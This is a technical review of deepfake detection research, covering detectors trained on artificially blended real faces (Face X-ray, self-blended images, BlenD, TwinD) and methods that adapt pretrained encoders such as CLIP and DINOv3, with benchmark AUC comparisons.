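Detectors trained on FF++ seem to respond mainly to a mismatch between a pasted face and the frame around it. A program can produce the same mismatch by blending real photographs, without a face-swap model. These artificial fakes are very easy to make and contain no generator patterns for a network to memorise. Researchers began training on them in 2018, well before anyone had tested what FF++ detectors learn.

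### Warped faces

Li and Lyu (2018), in *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts*, exploited a limitation of the face-swap programs of the time, which produced faces of one fixed size. To fit such a face into a frame, the program has to scale, rotate and shear it, so its sharpness no longer matches its surroundings. Li and Lyu imitated this mismatch on 24,442 photographs of real faces by aligning each face at a random scale, blurring it slightly and warping it back into place. They then trained a network to tell the altered photographs from the untouched ones. They did not have to train a deepfake model, which would have taken about 72 hours on one graphics card.

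Their ResNet-50 network had a frame-level AUC of 0.974 on UADFV. On DeepfakeTIMIT, it scored 0.999 on fakes from a program that generates 64-pixel faces, but 0.932 on those from a 128-pixel version. Larger generated faces need less stretching and leave a weaker trace, so the method soon became less effective. A year later, *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* reported that its AUC on Celeb-DF was 0.538.

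### Face X-ray

The Microsoft and Peking University team behind Face X-ray targeted the blending step itself, which nearly all face-swap programs share whatever their resolution. If M is the blending mask's value at a pixel, the pixel's value in the face X-ray is

B = 4 × M × (1 − M)

The face X-ray's value at each pixel, B, is 0 where the pixel comes entirely from one picture, 0.75 where the mix is one quarter to three quarters, and 1 where both pictures contribute equally. The face X-ray of a blended image is therefore black except for a bright line along the seam, while an untouched photograph's is black everywhere. One network predicts the face X-ray, and a small classifier uses it to decide whether the image is real or blended.

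To make training examples, the team took a real face and compared its landmarks with those of faces from other videos. The software picked one of the 100 closest matches at random, shifted its average colour towards that of the first face, and blended it into the first face using a mask. The software made the mask by outlining the landmarks, then randomly distorting and blurring the result so that its shape varied between examples. Because the software drew the mask, the team knew the correct X-ray for every example.

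Trained only on these blends, Face X-ray reached AUCs between 0.981 and 0.992 on the four FF++ methods in uncompressed video, with an average of 0.985. An Xception trained only on FaceSwap fakes averaged 0.749. Most of the improvement came from the training images, since an Xception trained to label the same blends "fake" averaged 0.959. Predicting the seam helped most on FaceSwap, where it raised the AUC from 0.893 to 0.982.

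Face X-ray's gains on other datasets are less certain. In the original paper, it scored 0.748 on the first version of Celeb-DF, compared with an oddly low 0.362 for the Xception baseline. *Can We Leave Deepfake Data Behind in Training Deepfake Detector?* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 earlier detectors under DeepfakeBench's common settings, and on the same dataset Xception scored 0.779 and Face X-ray 0.709. Face X-ray also did much worse on compressed video, with its score in the original paper falling from 0.874 on lightly compressed FF++ videos to 0.616 on heavily compressed ones.

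*Learning Self-Consistency for Deepfake Detection*, published a year after Face X-ray, also blended pairs of real faces. It used more varied masks because a network may learn to look only at the outline of the face if the seam always falls there.

### How to make a self-blended image

Two different people's faces rarely fit together well, even with similar landmarks, and some of the resulting blends look obviously wrong. Finding a partner for each face also takes a search through other videos, which grows with the size of the dataset. Researchers at the University of Tokyo avoided both problems in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (2022) by blending each face with an altered copy of itself. The procedure has six steps:

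1. Copy a real photograph twice. One copy, the source, will supply the face, and the other, the target, will supply the rest of the picture.
2. Pick one of the copies at random. Shift its colours, brightness and contrast slightly, then sharpen it or lower its resolution.
3. Resize the source a little, with separate factors for height and width, and move it a short distance. The facial features and the edge of the face then no longer line up exactly with the target.
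4. Draw a mask around the facial landmarks, distort its shape at random, and resize and move it together with the source. Blur it twice, which softens the edge and makes the mask slightly larger or smaller.
5. Multiply the mask by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The software chooses 1 half of the time.
6. Blend the two copies with the usual formula, I = M × source + (1 − M) × target, and label the result "fake".

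Suppose a pixel in the middle of the face has a brightness of 140 in the target and 152 in the source. With the mask at full strength, the blended pixel is 152. If the software multiplies the mask by 0.25, the blended pixel is 0.25 × 152 + 0.75 × 140 = 143. Near the edge, where the mask has dropped to half that value, a pixel with the same two brightnesses would blend to 141.5. A person would not notice such a change.

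The matching "real" example is the target copy, including any alteration from step 2. If the network were trained on the original photograph instead, it could learn to label recoloured or sharpened pictures as fake without detecting a seam.

The Tokyo team made the fakes subtle because they expected deepfakes to keep improving. As face-swap programs get better, the new face matches the old one more closely in shape, colour and detail, and blending a photograph with itself already produces a close match. Obvious fakes would also be less useful for training, because the network could classify them without learning to detect faint traces.

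The paper's supplement tests how much each part of the idea matters. All rows use the same EfficientNet-B4 network and real videos from FF++, and the scores are video-level AUCs.

| Training fakes | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC preview | DFDC | FFIW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar faces, as in Face X-ray | 0.694 | 0.687 | 0.666 | 0.857 |
| Two similar faces, with the alterations from step 2 | 0.790 | 0.743 | 0.720 | 0.831 |
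| Self-blended images | 0.932 | 0.862 | 0.724 | 0.848 |
| Half self-blended, half two faces | 0.894 | 0.829 | 0.719 | 0.835 |

Blending a face with itself instead of with another face improves detection considerably on Celeb-DF v2 and the DFDC preview. On the full DFDC, nearly all of the gain comes from the alterations. On FFIW, a dataset of scenes with several people, the older two-face method did slightly better than self-blending.

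Removing individual steps also affected some datasets more than others. Without the resizing and shifting, AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.853 on Celeb-DF v2 and from 0.848 to 0.747 on FFIW. The Tokyo team concluded that the most useful clue differs between datasets because each comes from different face-swap software. Choosing a fixed recipe for artificial fakes therefore means guessing which flaws future deepfakes will have.

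### Why the DFDC score was low

In the Tokyo team's comparison, the self-blended detector beat the earlier detectors on Celeb-DF v2, where the previous best score was 0.900. On DFDC it scored 0.724, only 1.4 points above FTCN. The paper doesn't directly explain the DFDC score, but its introduction says that earlier blending methods did poorly on the DFDC datasets because strong compression and extreme exposure hide the traces used for detection.

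Damage to the video probably also explains part of the self-blended detector's poor performance. It had an AUC of 0.996 on uncompressed FF++ video, but scored 0.818 when Cheng and colleagues retested it on lightly compressed video. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the retest scored single frames and used a different training setup, but averaging over frames usually adds only a few points. The Tokyo team trained with compression and colour changes, but without the noise, blur and overlaid objects that Facebook added to the DFDC test clips.

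Missed faces explain less of the detector's low AUC on DFDC. The detector gives a score of 0.5 to any video in which it finds no face, which lowers AUC. But it still reached an AUC of only 0.768 on the easier selection of DFDC clips, where face detection had worked.

### Mixing artificial fakes with real deepfakes

Cheng and colleagues found that simply combining artificially blended faces with actual deepfakes in training made detectors worse on new data. This is surprising because actual deepfakes contain evidence that the blended faces lack, such as generator patterns and a mixture of two identities, so training on both should work better than training on either alone.

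Cheng and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 on self-blended images, blends of two faces, and the FF++ deepfakes. Trained on the blends alone, the network averaged a frame-level AUC of 0.807 on three unseen datasets. Adding the deepfakes raised its score on FF++ from 0.810 to 0.935 but lowered the average on unseen datasets to 0.781. The network may have switched to cues specific to the four FF++ programs, but Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to its disorderly representation of the different kinds of fake.

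They got a better result by arranging the training images in order, from real faces to self-blended images, blends of two faces and finally deepfakes. Each step adds one kind of evidence. The network answers three yes-or-no questions, about blending, mixed identity and generator patterns, and the correct answers are:

| Image | Blending | Mixed identity | Generator patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real face | no | no | no |
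| Self-blended image | yes | no | no |
| Blend of two faces | yes | yes | no |
| Deepfake | yes | yes | yes |

During training, the method also mixes the features of neighbouring types, so the network learns a gradual transition between them. It averaged 0.855 on the three unseen datasets. On the full DFDC, however, the choice of training fakes made little difference. The method scored 0.724, compared with 0.714 for self-blended images and 0.696 for EfficientNet-B4 trained on deepfakes alone.

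Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their ordering assumes deepfakes are easier to recognise than blends, which may stop being true as deepfakes improve. Simple mixing also doesn't always hurt performance, since adding self-blended images to FF++ helped the much larger Perception Encoder.

### BlenD

Yermakov and colleagues followed up their Alpha Blending Hypothesis with BlenD, a detector that also uses a different set of real photographs for training. It uses 25,000 real faces from 50 sources in ScaleDF, a very large collection of real and fake images, and none of the collection's fakes. During training, the software makes one self-blended copy of each photograph with the original 2022 settings. The network is the Perception Encoder, and training adjusts only about 106,000 of its 316 million weights, or 0.03%.

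BlenD averaged a video-level AUC of 0.913 over 15 datasets. The best single detector trained on FF++ was the DINOv3 version of GenD, which averaged 0.907. The CLIP version averaged 0.905, and GenD-PE, which has the same backbone as BlenD, averaged 0.904. The table compares BlenD with GenD-PE and FS-VFM on eight of the datasets.

| Dataset | BlenD | GenD-PE | FS-VFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoDF | 0.947 | 0.834 | 0.858 |
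| FaceShifter | 0.943 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| FFIW | 0.965 | 0.933 | 0.906 |
| RedFace | 0.793 | 0.767 | 0.746 |
| DFDC | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.855 |
| Celeb-DF v2 | 0.900 | 0.958 | 0.954 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 0.756 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 0.794 | 0.899 | 0.851 |

BlenD's overall lead depends mostly on KoDF, where it is 11 points ahead of GenD-PE. Without that dataset, its lead over GenD-PE in the average score would shrink from 0.9 points to 0.2. BlenD has the highest score of the eight detectors in the paper's main comparison on seven of the 15 datasets.

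BlenD's weights were trained without real deepfakes, but deepfakes did help to choose among its saved versions. Yermakov and colleagues chose the final version by its AUC on validation videos that include deepfakes from Celeb-DF++, FFIW and both versions of DeepSpeak. The Tokyo team instead validated only on real videos and self-blended images.

Even so, it's remarkable that a detector can match the best FF++-trained models without training on a single deepfake.

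### Replacing a dataset's own fakes

Better photographs and a better network could both have contributed to BlenD's result, but a separate experiment by the same team isolates the effect of the fakes. Using the first frame of each video, the team trained the Perception Encoder on each of five datasets twice, once with the dataset's own fakes and once with the same number of self-blended images made from its real videos. The "other datasets" columns give the average AUC over the 14 datasets that the network had not trained on.

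| Real videos from | Same dataset, own fakes | Same dataset, self-blended | Other datasets, own fakes | Other datasets, self-blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF++ | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| FFIW | 0.994 | 0.976 | 0.815 | 0.917 |
| DeepSpeak v1.1 | 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.820 | 0.907 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 0.996 | 0.801 | 0.676 | 0.900 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 0.953 | 0.860 | 0.745 | 0.896 |

Training on a dataset's own fakes always gives a better score on that dataset than training on self-blended images. On other datasets, self-blended images give the better score in four cases out of five, by 9 to 22 points. The network trained on DeepSpeak v2's own fakes scored 0.316 on DFDM, far below chance, but it scored 0.983 when trained on self-blended images instead.

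FF++ is the exception, and Yermakov and colleagues say this supports their hypothesis. All its fakes have a manipulated face blended into a real frame, so in their view a network trained on them already learns to look for blending, and self-blended images add little. The near-equal scores fit this explanation, but it can't be complete, because FFIW's fakes are also pasted into real frames and a network trained on them transferred much worse. Perhaps the older FF++ programs leave coarser seams, which a network learns first. The experiment can't settle this, because replacing all of a dataset's fakes at once changed the seams, the generator patterns and the identities together.

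The results also suggest that BlenD's 50 sources give it little advantage on average. The network trained on FFIW's real videos with self-blended fakes averages 0.916 on the 13 datasets that appear in both comparisons, and BlenD averages 0.918. The choice of real footage can still matter a lot on a particular dataset. On KoDF, self-blended training scored 0.843 with FF++'s real videos and at least 0.934 with those from FFIW or either version of DeepSpeak.

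Yermakov and colleagues trained on between 10 and 5,000 images per source and repeated each run with eight random selections. The average AUC rose steadily as they added images, then flattened at around 5,000 real images in total, a fifth of the number BlenD uses.

DFDC remained difficult for these detectors. The five networks trained with self-blended fakes scored between 0.791 and 0.835, whichever real videos they trained on, and BlenD scored 0.810. In the same comparison, Forensics Adapter scored 0.856 and Effort 0.848, both with FF++ training. Large changes to the real photographs have changed the DFDC scores of detectors like BlenD by only a few points, which again suggests that the damaged test clips hide the seams these detectors rely on.

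### When nothing is pasted

Face X-ray warned in 2019 that its method might fail on fully synthetic images, but considered this a minor problem because a convincing fake of a particular scene then usually required blending. The 2022 detector trained on self-blended images had the same weakness, scoring 0.691 on faces generated entirely by StyleGAN.

BlenD scores 0.550 on LivePortrait and 0.623 on MEMO, two programs used in DeepSpeak v2 that do not paste a generated face back into the original frame. It also does poorly on the reenactments in Celeb-DF++, scoring 0.662 against 0.908 for GenD-PE. GenD-PE beats it on face swaps in the newer datasets too, scoring 0.996 against 0.870 on RedFace and 0.936 against 0.918 on Celeb-DF++.

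The same team addressed the missing seam in November 2026. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *TwinD*, train on two kinds of artificial fake, which they call twins because each one comes from a real frame that appears next to it in training. A blob twin simplifies the self-blended image. It replaces the face-shaped mask with a soft round patch:

M = 2^(−(d/ρ)^8)

Here d is a pixel's distance from the centre of the patch and ρ is the patch's radius. M is 0.89 at 0.8 times the radius, 0.5 at the radius and 0.05 at 1.2 times the radius, so the edge is narrow but smooth. The software doesn't need facial landmarks. Over ten datasets of pasted faces, detectors trained on blob twins scored 0.9 points higher than detectors trained the same way on self-blended images, so a blending detector apparently doesn't need to be trained on seams that follow the shape of a face.

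Training on blob twins alone gave an average AUC of 0.972 on those ten datasets but only 0.734 on five datasets in which a program generates the whole frame. To close this gap, the team added reconstruction twins. The software passes a real frame through the autoencoder of CogVideoX, an open video generator. The resulting picture is almost the same but contains faint traces of the decoder. The software then restores the original pixels in random parts of the frame, so the network must learn to find decoder traces even when they cover only some of it.

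TwinD, trained on both kinds of twin and the FF++ fakes, averages 0.981 on the pasted faces and 0.956 on the fully generated frames. Its average over all 19 datasets is 0.963, against 0.874 for GenD-PE. The team fixed the training length in advance and used no validation videos, so the concern about how they chose BlenD's final version doesn't apply. Training on actual deepfakes still helped a little, as single networks averaged 0.943 when trained on twins alone and 0.961 when the FF++ fakes were added.

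DFDC is not among the 19 datasets, and TwinD's results on the others don't reliably predict how it would perform there. Yermakov and colleagues found that noise and reduced resolution lower TwinD's AUC more than that of older detectors, probably because both hide the fine traces a decoder leaves. Facebook added noise to the DFDC test clips and reduced their resolution.

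## Pretraining on other data and adjusting few weights

Besides using artificial blends as training fakes, researchers can change what the network learns before it trains on any fakes.

A network trained only on FF++ learns from 720 real videos and the output of four programs. Yan and colleagues found that the features of an Xception trained this way varied in only about two directions. A network can instead first learn another task, such as matching photographs to captions, from millions of pictures that include no deepfakes. That task requires many different features, and the FF++ fakes have no influence on which ones the network learns. A classifier that uses these features is less likely to depend on a quirk of four programs from 2018 and 2019. This only works if some of the features happen to respond to forgery and later training on FF++ doesn't overwrite them.

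The pretrained features come from three kinds of training, two of which are self-supervised, meaning that the task comes from the data itself. Some networks learn from unlabelled faces, for example by filling in hidden parts of a face. Others, such as the DINO family, learn from unlabelled images of all kinds. In DINO training, a "student" network receives one version of an image and learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network for another version. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

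CLIP, by contrast, learns to place a picture's features close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. People wrote the captions, though not as training labels, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) class CLIP as weakly supervised in *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection*. They add that captions rarely describe the fine detail that face forensics needs.

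### Learning from people talking

*Lips Don't Lie* introduced LipForensics, a detector that first learns to lipread. Most face manipulations alter the mouth and often get its movement wrong, for instance by not quite closing the lips on some sounds. Video compression destroys fine pixel patterns but largely preserves movement.

LipForensics takes 25 consecutive greyscale frames, cropped to the mouth. One network turns each frame into 512 numbers, and a second tracks how those numbers change over the clip. Both are first trained to name the word spoken in more than 500,000 labelled clips of people talking. LipForensics then replaces the word classifier with a real-or-fake one, freezes the frame network and trains only the second network on FF++. Freezing stops the frame network from learning pixel patterns particular to the FF++ fakes.

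A year later, Haliassos, Mira and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Real Talking Faces via Self-Supervision for Robust Forgery Detection*, removed the need for word labels. Their detector, RealForensics, uses the whole face and has two training stages. The first stage takes 25 frames of a real talking face together with the sound, and runs a student and a teacher for each. The video student has to predict the audio teacher's features, and the audio student the video teacher's:

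L = ½‖z_a − p_v‖² + ½‖z_v − p_a‖²

The teachers' features for sound and video are z_a and z_v. The video student's prediction of z_a is p_v, and the audio student's prediction of z_v is p_a. To predict well, a student must extract what the face and voice have in common, such as the sounds being formed, the emotion and the speaker's identity. The students predict these features frame by frame. When they predicted one summary per clip instead, the detector's accuracy on FaceShifter fell from 97.1% to between 70.7% and 87.9%, depending on the other settings.

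The second stage uses no audio. The network starts from the video student's weights and learns to separate real clips from fakes. On real clips, it must also keep predicting the features of the video teacher, which is frozen. This helps it retain what it learned about natural faces. Each training batch has 256 real clips and 32 fakes, because real clips are easy to collect.

The table gives video-level AUC after training on FF++. DeeperForensics, like FaceShifter, applies a newer face-swap program to the real videos of FF++.

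| Detector | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC | FaceShifter | DeeperForensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.737 | 0.709 | 0.720 | 0.845 |
| LipForensics network, no pretraining | 0.625 | 0.655 | 0.847 | 0.848 |
| Lipreading first, all weights retrained | 0.707 | 0.709 | 0.939 | 0.957 |
| LipForensics (frame network frozen) | 0.824 | 0.735 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| RealForensics network, no pretraining | 0.694 | 0.681 | 0.879 | 0.893 |
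| RealForensics | 0.869 | 0.759 | 0.997 | 0.993 |

Pretraining on lipreading and freezing weights each help on all four datasets, and on Celeb-DF v2 freezing helps more than the pretraining does. Most of the benefit in RealForensics comes from the pretrained starting weights, which raised accuracy on FaceShifter from 82.1% to 95.0%. The extra prediction task added another two points. Only adding the 500,000 real clips as extra "real" examples helped much less than pretraining on them.

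The choice of pretraining task matters too. *Lips Don't Lie* tested a network pretrained to recognise faces, which reached 64.3% accuracy on FaceShifter, against 83.2% for the lipreading network with all weights retrained. The two networks had different designs, so the task may not account for the whole gap.

Scores improved least on DFDC. Both detectors were tested on the same 3,215 easier DFDC clips on which SBI, a detector trained on blended photographs, scores 0.768, and neither beats it. When Haliassos and colleagues pretrained RealForensics on about a million clips from another collection, VoxCeleb2, it scored 0.789 on DFDC, but its score on Celeb-DF v2 fell to 0.829.

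These results also suggest that damaged clips are only part of what makes DFDC hard. Haliassos and colleagues damaged FF++ test clips in seven ways, each at five strengths. RealForensics averaged 0.956 on them, LipForensics 0.925 and Xception 0.783. On compressed clips RealForensics scored 0.976 and LipForensics 0.956, both far above Xception. Detectors that withstand damage this well still score about 0.75 on DFDC, so the footage itself must be part of the reason. *Lips Don't Lie* attributes the difficulty to filming conditions, including extreme poses and dim light. Noise may also contribute, since RealForensics scored only 0.797 on noisy clips and LipForensics 0.738, and Facebook added noise to some DFDC clips.

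LipForensics and RealForensics both need video, and LipForensics would probably miss a fake whose mouth is covered or unaltered. Haliassos and colleagues also warn that RealForensics often assigns high confidence to its wrong predictions.

### Rebuilding hidden parts of a face

*FSFM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses still pictures. Its network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. FSFM hides 75% of them, or 147, and the network has to rebuild the missing pixels from the other 49.

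Earlier methods of this kind hide patches at random. On a face, that can cover both eyes completely, or leave so much skin visible that the network fills the gaps by copying neighbouring patches. FSFM first uses a program to divide the face into regions such as eyes, nose, mouth and hair. It then hides all of one region and an equal proportion of each of the others. If it picks the nose, and the nose takes up 12 patches, it hides all 12 and 135 of the remaining 184, or about 73% of each other region. The network has to infer the nose from the rest of the face, but still has part of every other region to work from.

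The training loss has three terms:

L = L_hidden + 0.007 × L_region + 0.1 × L_match

L_hidden is the mean squared error over the pixels of all hidden patches, and L_region is the same error over the region that is completely hidden. L_match compares the features of two networks, as in DINO. The teacher receives the complete face, while the student receives only the visible quarter and is trained to produce matching features. L_match is the negative cosine similarity between the two networks' features, so its minimum is −1, reached when they point in the same direction.

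FSFM pretrains a network on 3.3 million photographs from VGGFace2, a face-recognition dataset, without using its labels. It then keeps only the encoder, adds a classifier and trains the whole network on FF++. The table compares the result with the same network, a mid-sized transformer called ViT-B, started from other weights. MAE is the masked-image method that FSFM builds on, and MCF was also pretrained on faces, about 20 million of them. The scores are video-level AUCs.

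| Starting weights | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC | DFDC preview | WildDeepfake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.641 | 0.667 | 0.726 | 0.604 | 0.659 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 0.862 | 0.745 | 0.821 | 0.812 | 0.810 |
| ImageNet, MAE | 0.795 | 0.759 | 0.871 | 0.810 | 0.809 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.805 | 0.769 | 0.846 | 0.821 | 0.810 |
| Faces, MCF | 0.803 | 0.736 | 0.826 | 0.798 | 0.791 |
| Faces, FSFM | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.897 | 0.870 | 0.879 |

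Its successor FS-VFM, from the same group, applies the same scheme to three sizes of transformer. The largest has about 303 million weights, roughly three and a half times as many as ViT-B.

### Self-supervision, data or size?

The table above gives little support to the idea that self-supervision is better in itself. Networks pretrained on ImageNet reached the same average whether they learned from labels, hidden patches or a teacher network. Pretraining on faces does not guarantee better results either. MCF learned from six times as many faces as FSFM and did worse than the ImageNet networks. MCF's designers built it for tasks such as recognising expressions, and a good face swap has a normal expression.

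Wang and colleagues also pretrained FSFM on smaller collections, which separates the effect of the training task from that of the data. With only 110,000 faces from FF++'s own real videos, it averaged 0.823 on the same four datasets. That is 16 points above random starting weights, even though almost all of that footage was also used later to train the detector. A plain MAE pretrained on the same faces averaged 0.795, so the special masking and the teacher together added about 3 points. FSFM's average rose to 0.839 with 600,000 faces and 0.879 with 3.3 million. The increase to 3.3 million faces therefore helped about twice as much as the better training task, although the larger collections also contain more varied people and photographs.

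Model size also seems to matter. When Yermakov and colleagues tested both detectors for their paper on alpha blending, FSFM averaged 0.832 over 15 datasets and the largest FS-VFM averaged 0.900. FS-VFM also used a revised pretraining recipe, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone.

Pretraining can also make a detector worse. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-B detectors only on the DeepFakes part of FF++ and tested them on faces made by diffusion models. The detector that started from random weights averaged 0.651. Detectors pretrained on ImageNet averaged between 0.431 and 0.484, worse than guessing, although they had scored above 0.99 on FF++. The team thinks the pretrained networks severely overfitted to the DeepFakes clips. FSFM, pretrained only on the FF++ faces for this test, reached 0.710.

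### Frozen features are not enough

If pretrained features already separated real faces from fakes, a detector would need only a linear classifier on top, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. While developing GenD, Yermakov and colleagues tested this by freezing three large encoders and training the classifier on FF++. They then also adjusted the encoders' normalisation layers, small components that rescale features between the main steps, and finally added two loss terms. They report each result as a video-level AUC averaged over five training runs.

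| Encoder | Test data | Classifier only | Normalisation layers too | With the extra losses (GenD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14 datasets | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| CLIP | DFDC | 0.753 | 0.854 | 0.864 |
| Perception Encoder | 14 datasets | 0.707 | 0.910 | 0.914 |
| Perception Encoder | DFDC | 0.672 | 0.819 | 0.822 |
| DINOv3 | 14 datasets | 0.749 | 0.913 | 0.916 |
| DINOv3 | DFDC | 0.690 | 0.844 | 0.856 |

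When only a classifier is trained on top of them, all three encoders do about as badly on unseen datasets as an ordinary Xception. Adjusting the normalisation layers, which hold 0.03% of the weights, adds 14 to 20 points and nearly removes the differences between the encoders. CLIP learned from captioned images and DINOv3 from images alone, but their final averages are within half a point of each other, so training with captions is no obvious disadvantage.

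A frozen network may contain more evidence of forgery than its last layer does. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on each layer of a frozen DINOv3, using Celeb-DF v2, and tested the classifiers on the 22 methods of Celeb-DF++. The best classifier used layer 6 of 24 and had an average frame-level AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.830 for Effort and 0.723 for Xception. The layer 11 classifier scored 0.483. The layer 6 figure is somewhat inflated because picking the best layer requires the test results.

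Pagon and colleagues conclude that such a benchmark largely rewards general understanding of images rather than forensic skill, but their result doesn't quite establish that. Early layers of a vision network mostly describe edges and textures, including those that form the seam around a pasted face. A general-purpose encoder could therefore pick up real traces of forgery in those layers without being trained to.

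Frozen features did much worse in another test, but low-resolution photographs probably explain a good part of the failure. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Limits of Vision Foundation Models in Facial Deepfake Detection*, Delibaşoğlu (2026) trained linear classifiers on about 21,000 real and 20,000 fake faces. Nearly all of the fakes were whole faces made by GANs. The tests used four parts of DF40, none of them face swaps. DINOv3 correctly labelled 88.8% and 90.6% of the images in two parts that contain whole-face synthesis, but only 53.2% and 31.9% in two parts that contain edited faces, where it labelled almost everything fake. The real photographs in the edited-face parts measure only about 90 by 120 pixels, so the software had to enlarge them, and the resulting blur could make them look generated. Delibaşoğlu names the low resolution as a primary cause, so the drop is weak evidence on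 whether edited faces are harder to detect.

The study shows that a larger encoder isn't necessarily more accurate. Nvidia's C-RADIOv4-H has 653 million weights, more than twice as many as DINOv3, but it was less accurate on the study's own test set (83.8% against 99.2%) and on one of the two whole-face parts.

The classifier's training data also matters. *SSAFE* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images, reports that a linear classifier on the frozen Perception Encoder beat specialised detectors once its training set was carefully selected. Those images had no pasted faces, so the result may not carry over to face swaps.

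### Why retraining everything can fail

Frozen features aren't enough, but when Yermakov and colleagues retrained the whole encoder on FF++, it overfitted rapidly. Validation AUC didn't improve after even one pass through the data.

LoRA, a common way to adapt a large network by training few weights, worked no better. It freezes each weight matrix and adds a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices. In the smallest version, of rank one, each correction is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Even this version reached a training AUC of 0.9999 within two passes through the data and, like full retraining, never improved on the validation videos. Adjusting only the normalisation layers, or only the constants that the network adds at each step, did raise validation AUC, which declined only later in training.

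Full retraining doesn't always fail. FSFM retrains all its weights on FF++ and still transfers well, possibly because it was pretrained on faces, has a smaller network or uses a different training recipe. Where full retraining does fail, the learning rate may be part of the cause. A rate that suits 100,000 weights may be far too high for 300 million, and a lower rate greatly improved one of Castaneda and colleagues' image detectors.

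### Effort: training only the unused directions

Effort changes CLIP's weight matrices but protects the parts that matter most to what CLIP already does. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with a strength called its singular value. Take a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It splits into two pieces:

| | First row | Second row | Singular value |
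|---|---|---|---|
| Main piece | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Remaining piece | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Sum | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | |

The main piece turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into zero. The remaining piece turns (1, −1) into (2, −2) and (1, 1) into zero. Effort freezes the main piece and trains the remaining one. If training triples the remaining piece, the rows of the matrix become (5, −1) and (−1, 5). An input of (1, 1) still gives (4, 4), but (1, −1) now gives (6, −6), so the network has become more sensitive to the second direction without losing sensitivity to the first.

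CLIP's matrices have around a thousand directions, and the strongest carry most of what it learned from captioned pictures. This may explain why Effort can succeed where LoRA failed. A LoRA correction can change any direction, including those CLIP already uses, so training can distort them. Effort's changes stay out of those directions as long as the part it trains remains at right angles to the part it freezes.

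Adjusting few weights lowers performance on familiar data. On FF++, Effort had the lowest average of the five detectors that Yermakov and colleagues compared. Its lowest score was 0.846 on NeuralTextures, which alters only the mouth. Gu and colleagues note that CLIP-based detectors tend to struggle with this method because it leaves the picture's overall content unchanged.

### Forensics Adapter: a second network beside CLIP

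Forensics Adapter runs a small network alongside CLIP and trains it to find the traces that blending leaves. This network adds the local evidence missing from CLIP's broad description of the face.

This builds an assumption about what a forgery looks like into the detector, and the results reflect it. In the same 14-dataset comparison, Forensics Adapter had the best score of the five detectors on DFDC and Celeb-DF v2, and the worst on Celeb-DF++, which contains many reenactments and talking faces. Its average was 0.884, almost the same as Effort's 0.885, though the two rarely did well on the same datasets.

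Gu and colleagues' DBCF also adds a trainable part to frozen encoders, but does not direct it at seams. It trains a small network to combine features from layers 5, 12, 18 and 24 of both CLIP and DINOv3. Using several layers seems a sensible precaution, since Pagon and colleagues found layer 6 much more useful than layer 11.

FS-VFM has a similar option called FS-Adapter, which sits on top of the frozen encoder and has 0.59 million weights, less than 0.2% as many as the encoder. Its training pulls together the features of real faces but not those of fakes, which have less in common. Wang and colleagues report that FS-Adapter generalised better than other pretrained encoders did after full retraining.

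### GenD: rescaling features

GenD leaves the weight matrices alone and trains only the normalisation layers and the final classifier. For each patch, a normalisation layer takes the list of features, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned scale and shift to each feature:

output = scale × (feature − μ)/σ + shift

Training the scales and shifts can strengthen some existing features and suppress others, but it can't combine them into new ones by changing the weight matrices. This limit makes it harder for the network to memorise the FF++ training videos. The large gain from this step also implies that the pretrained encoders already had features that respond to forgery, but that these were too weak by the last layer for a linear classifier to use.

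The encoder describes each face crop with 1,024 numbers. GenD divides this list by its length, so every crop becomes a point at distance 1 from the origin, on the surface of a sphere. It then trains with three loss terms, here with the weights used for CLIP:

L = cross-entropy + 0.1 × L_align + 0.5 × L_uniform

L_align = average of ‖x − y‖² over pairs with the same label

L_uniform = ln(average of e^(−2‖x − y‖²) over all pairs)

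L_align is small when real faces lie close to other real faces and fakes close to other fakes. L_uniform is small when the points spread out over the whole sphere. The two terms conflict, and their weights set the balance between them.

If all the real faces sit at one point and all the fakes at the opposite point, L_align is 0. Half of all pairs have a squared distance of 0 and half have a squared distance of 4, so L_uniform is about ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the two terms contribute −0.35 to the loss. If the points are instead scattered in all directions in a space with 1,024 dimensions, almost any two are nearly at right angles, with a squared distance of about 2. L_align is then about 2 and L_uniform about −4, so the two terms contribute about 0.2 − 2 = −1.8.

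Scattered points therefore give a much lower loss than two tight clusters. The classifier still needs real and fake faces to differ along one direction, but the penalty pushes the network to keep using the other directions. This works against the kind of collapse that Yan and colleagues saw in Xception. The benefit is small, at 0.3 to 0.9 points on the 14-dataset average. When the same group built BlenD, they left out both terms to avoid tuning their weights.

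GenD averages 0.912 to 0.916, about three points above Effort and Forensics Adapter, although it was tuned on data resembling several of the test sets. GenD, the simplest of the three adaptations, is thus at least as good as the other two, and it trains in only a few hours on one graphics processor.

### Averaging two detectors

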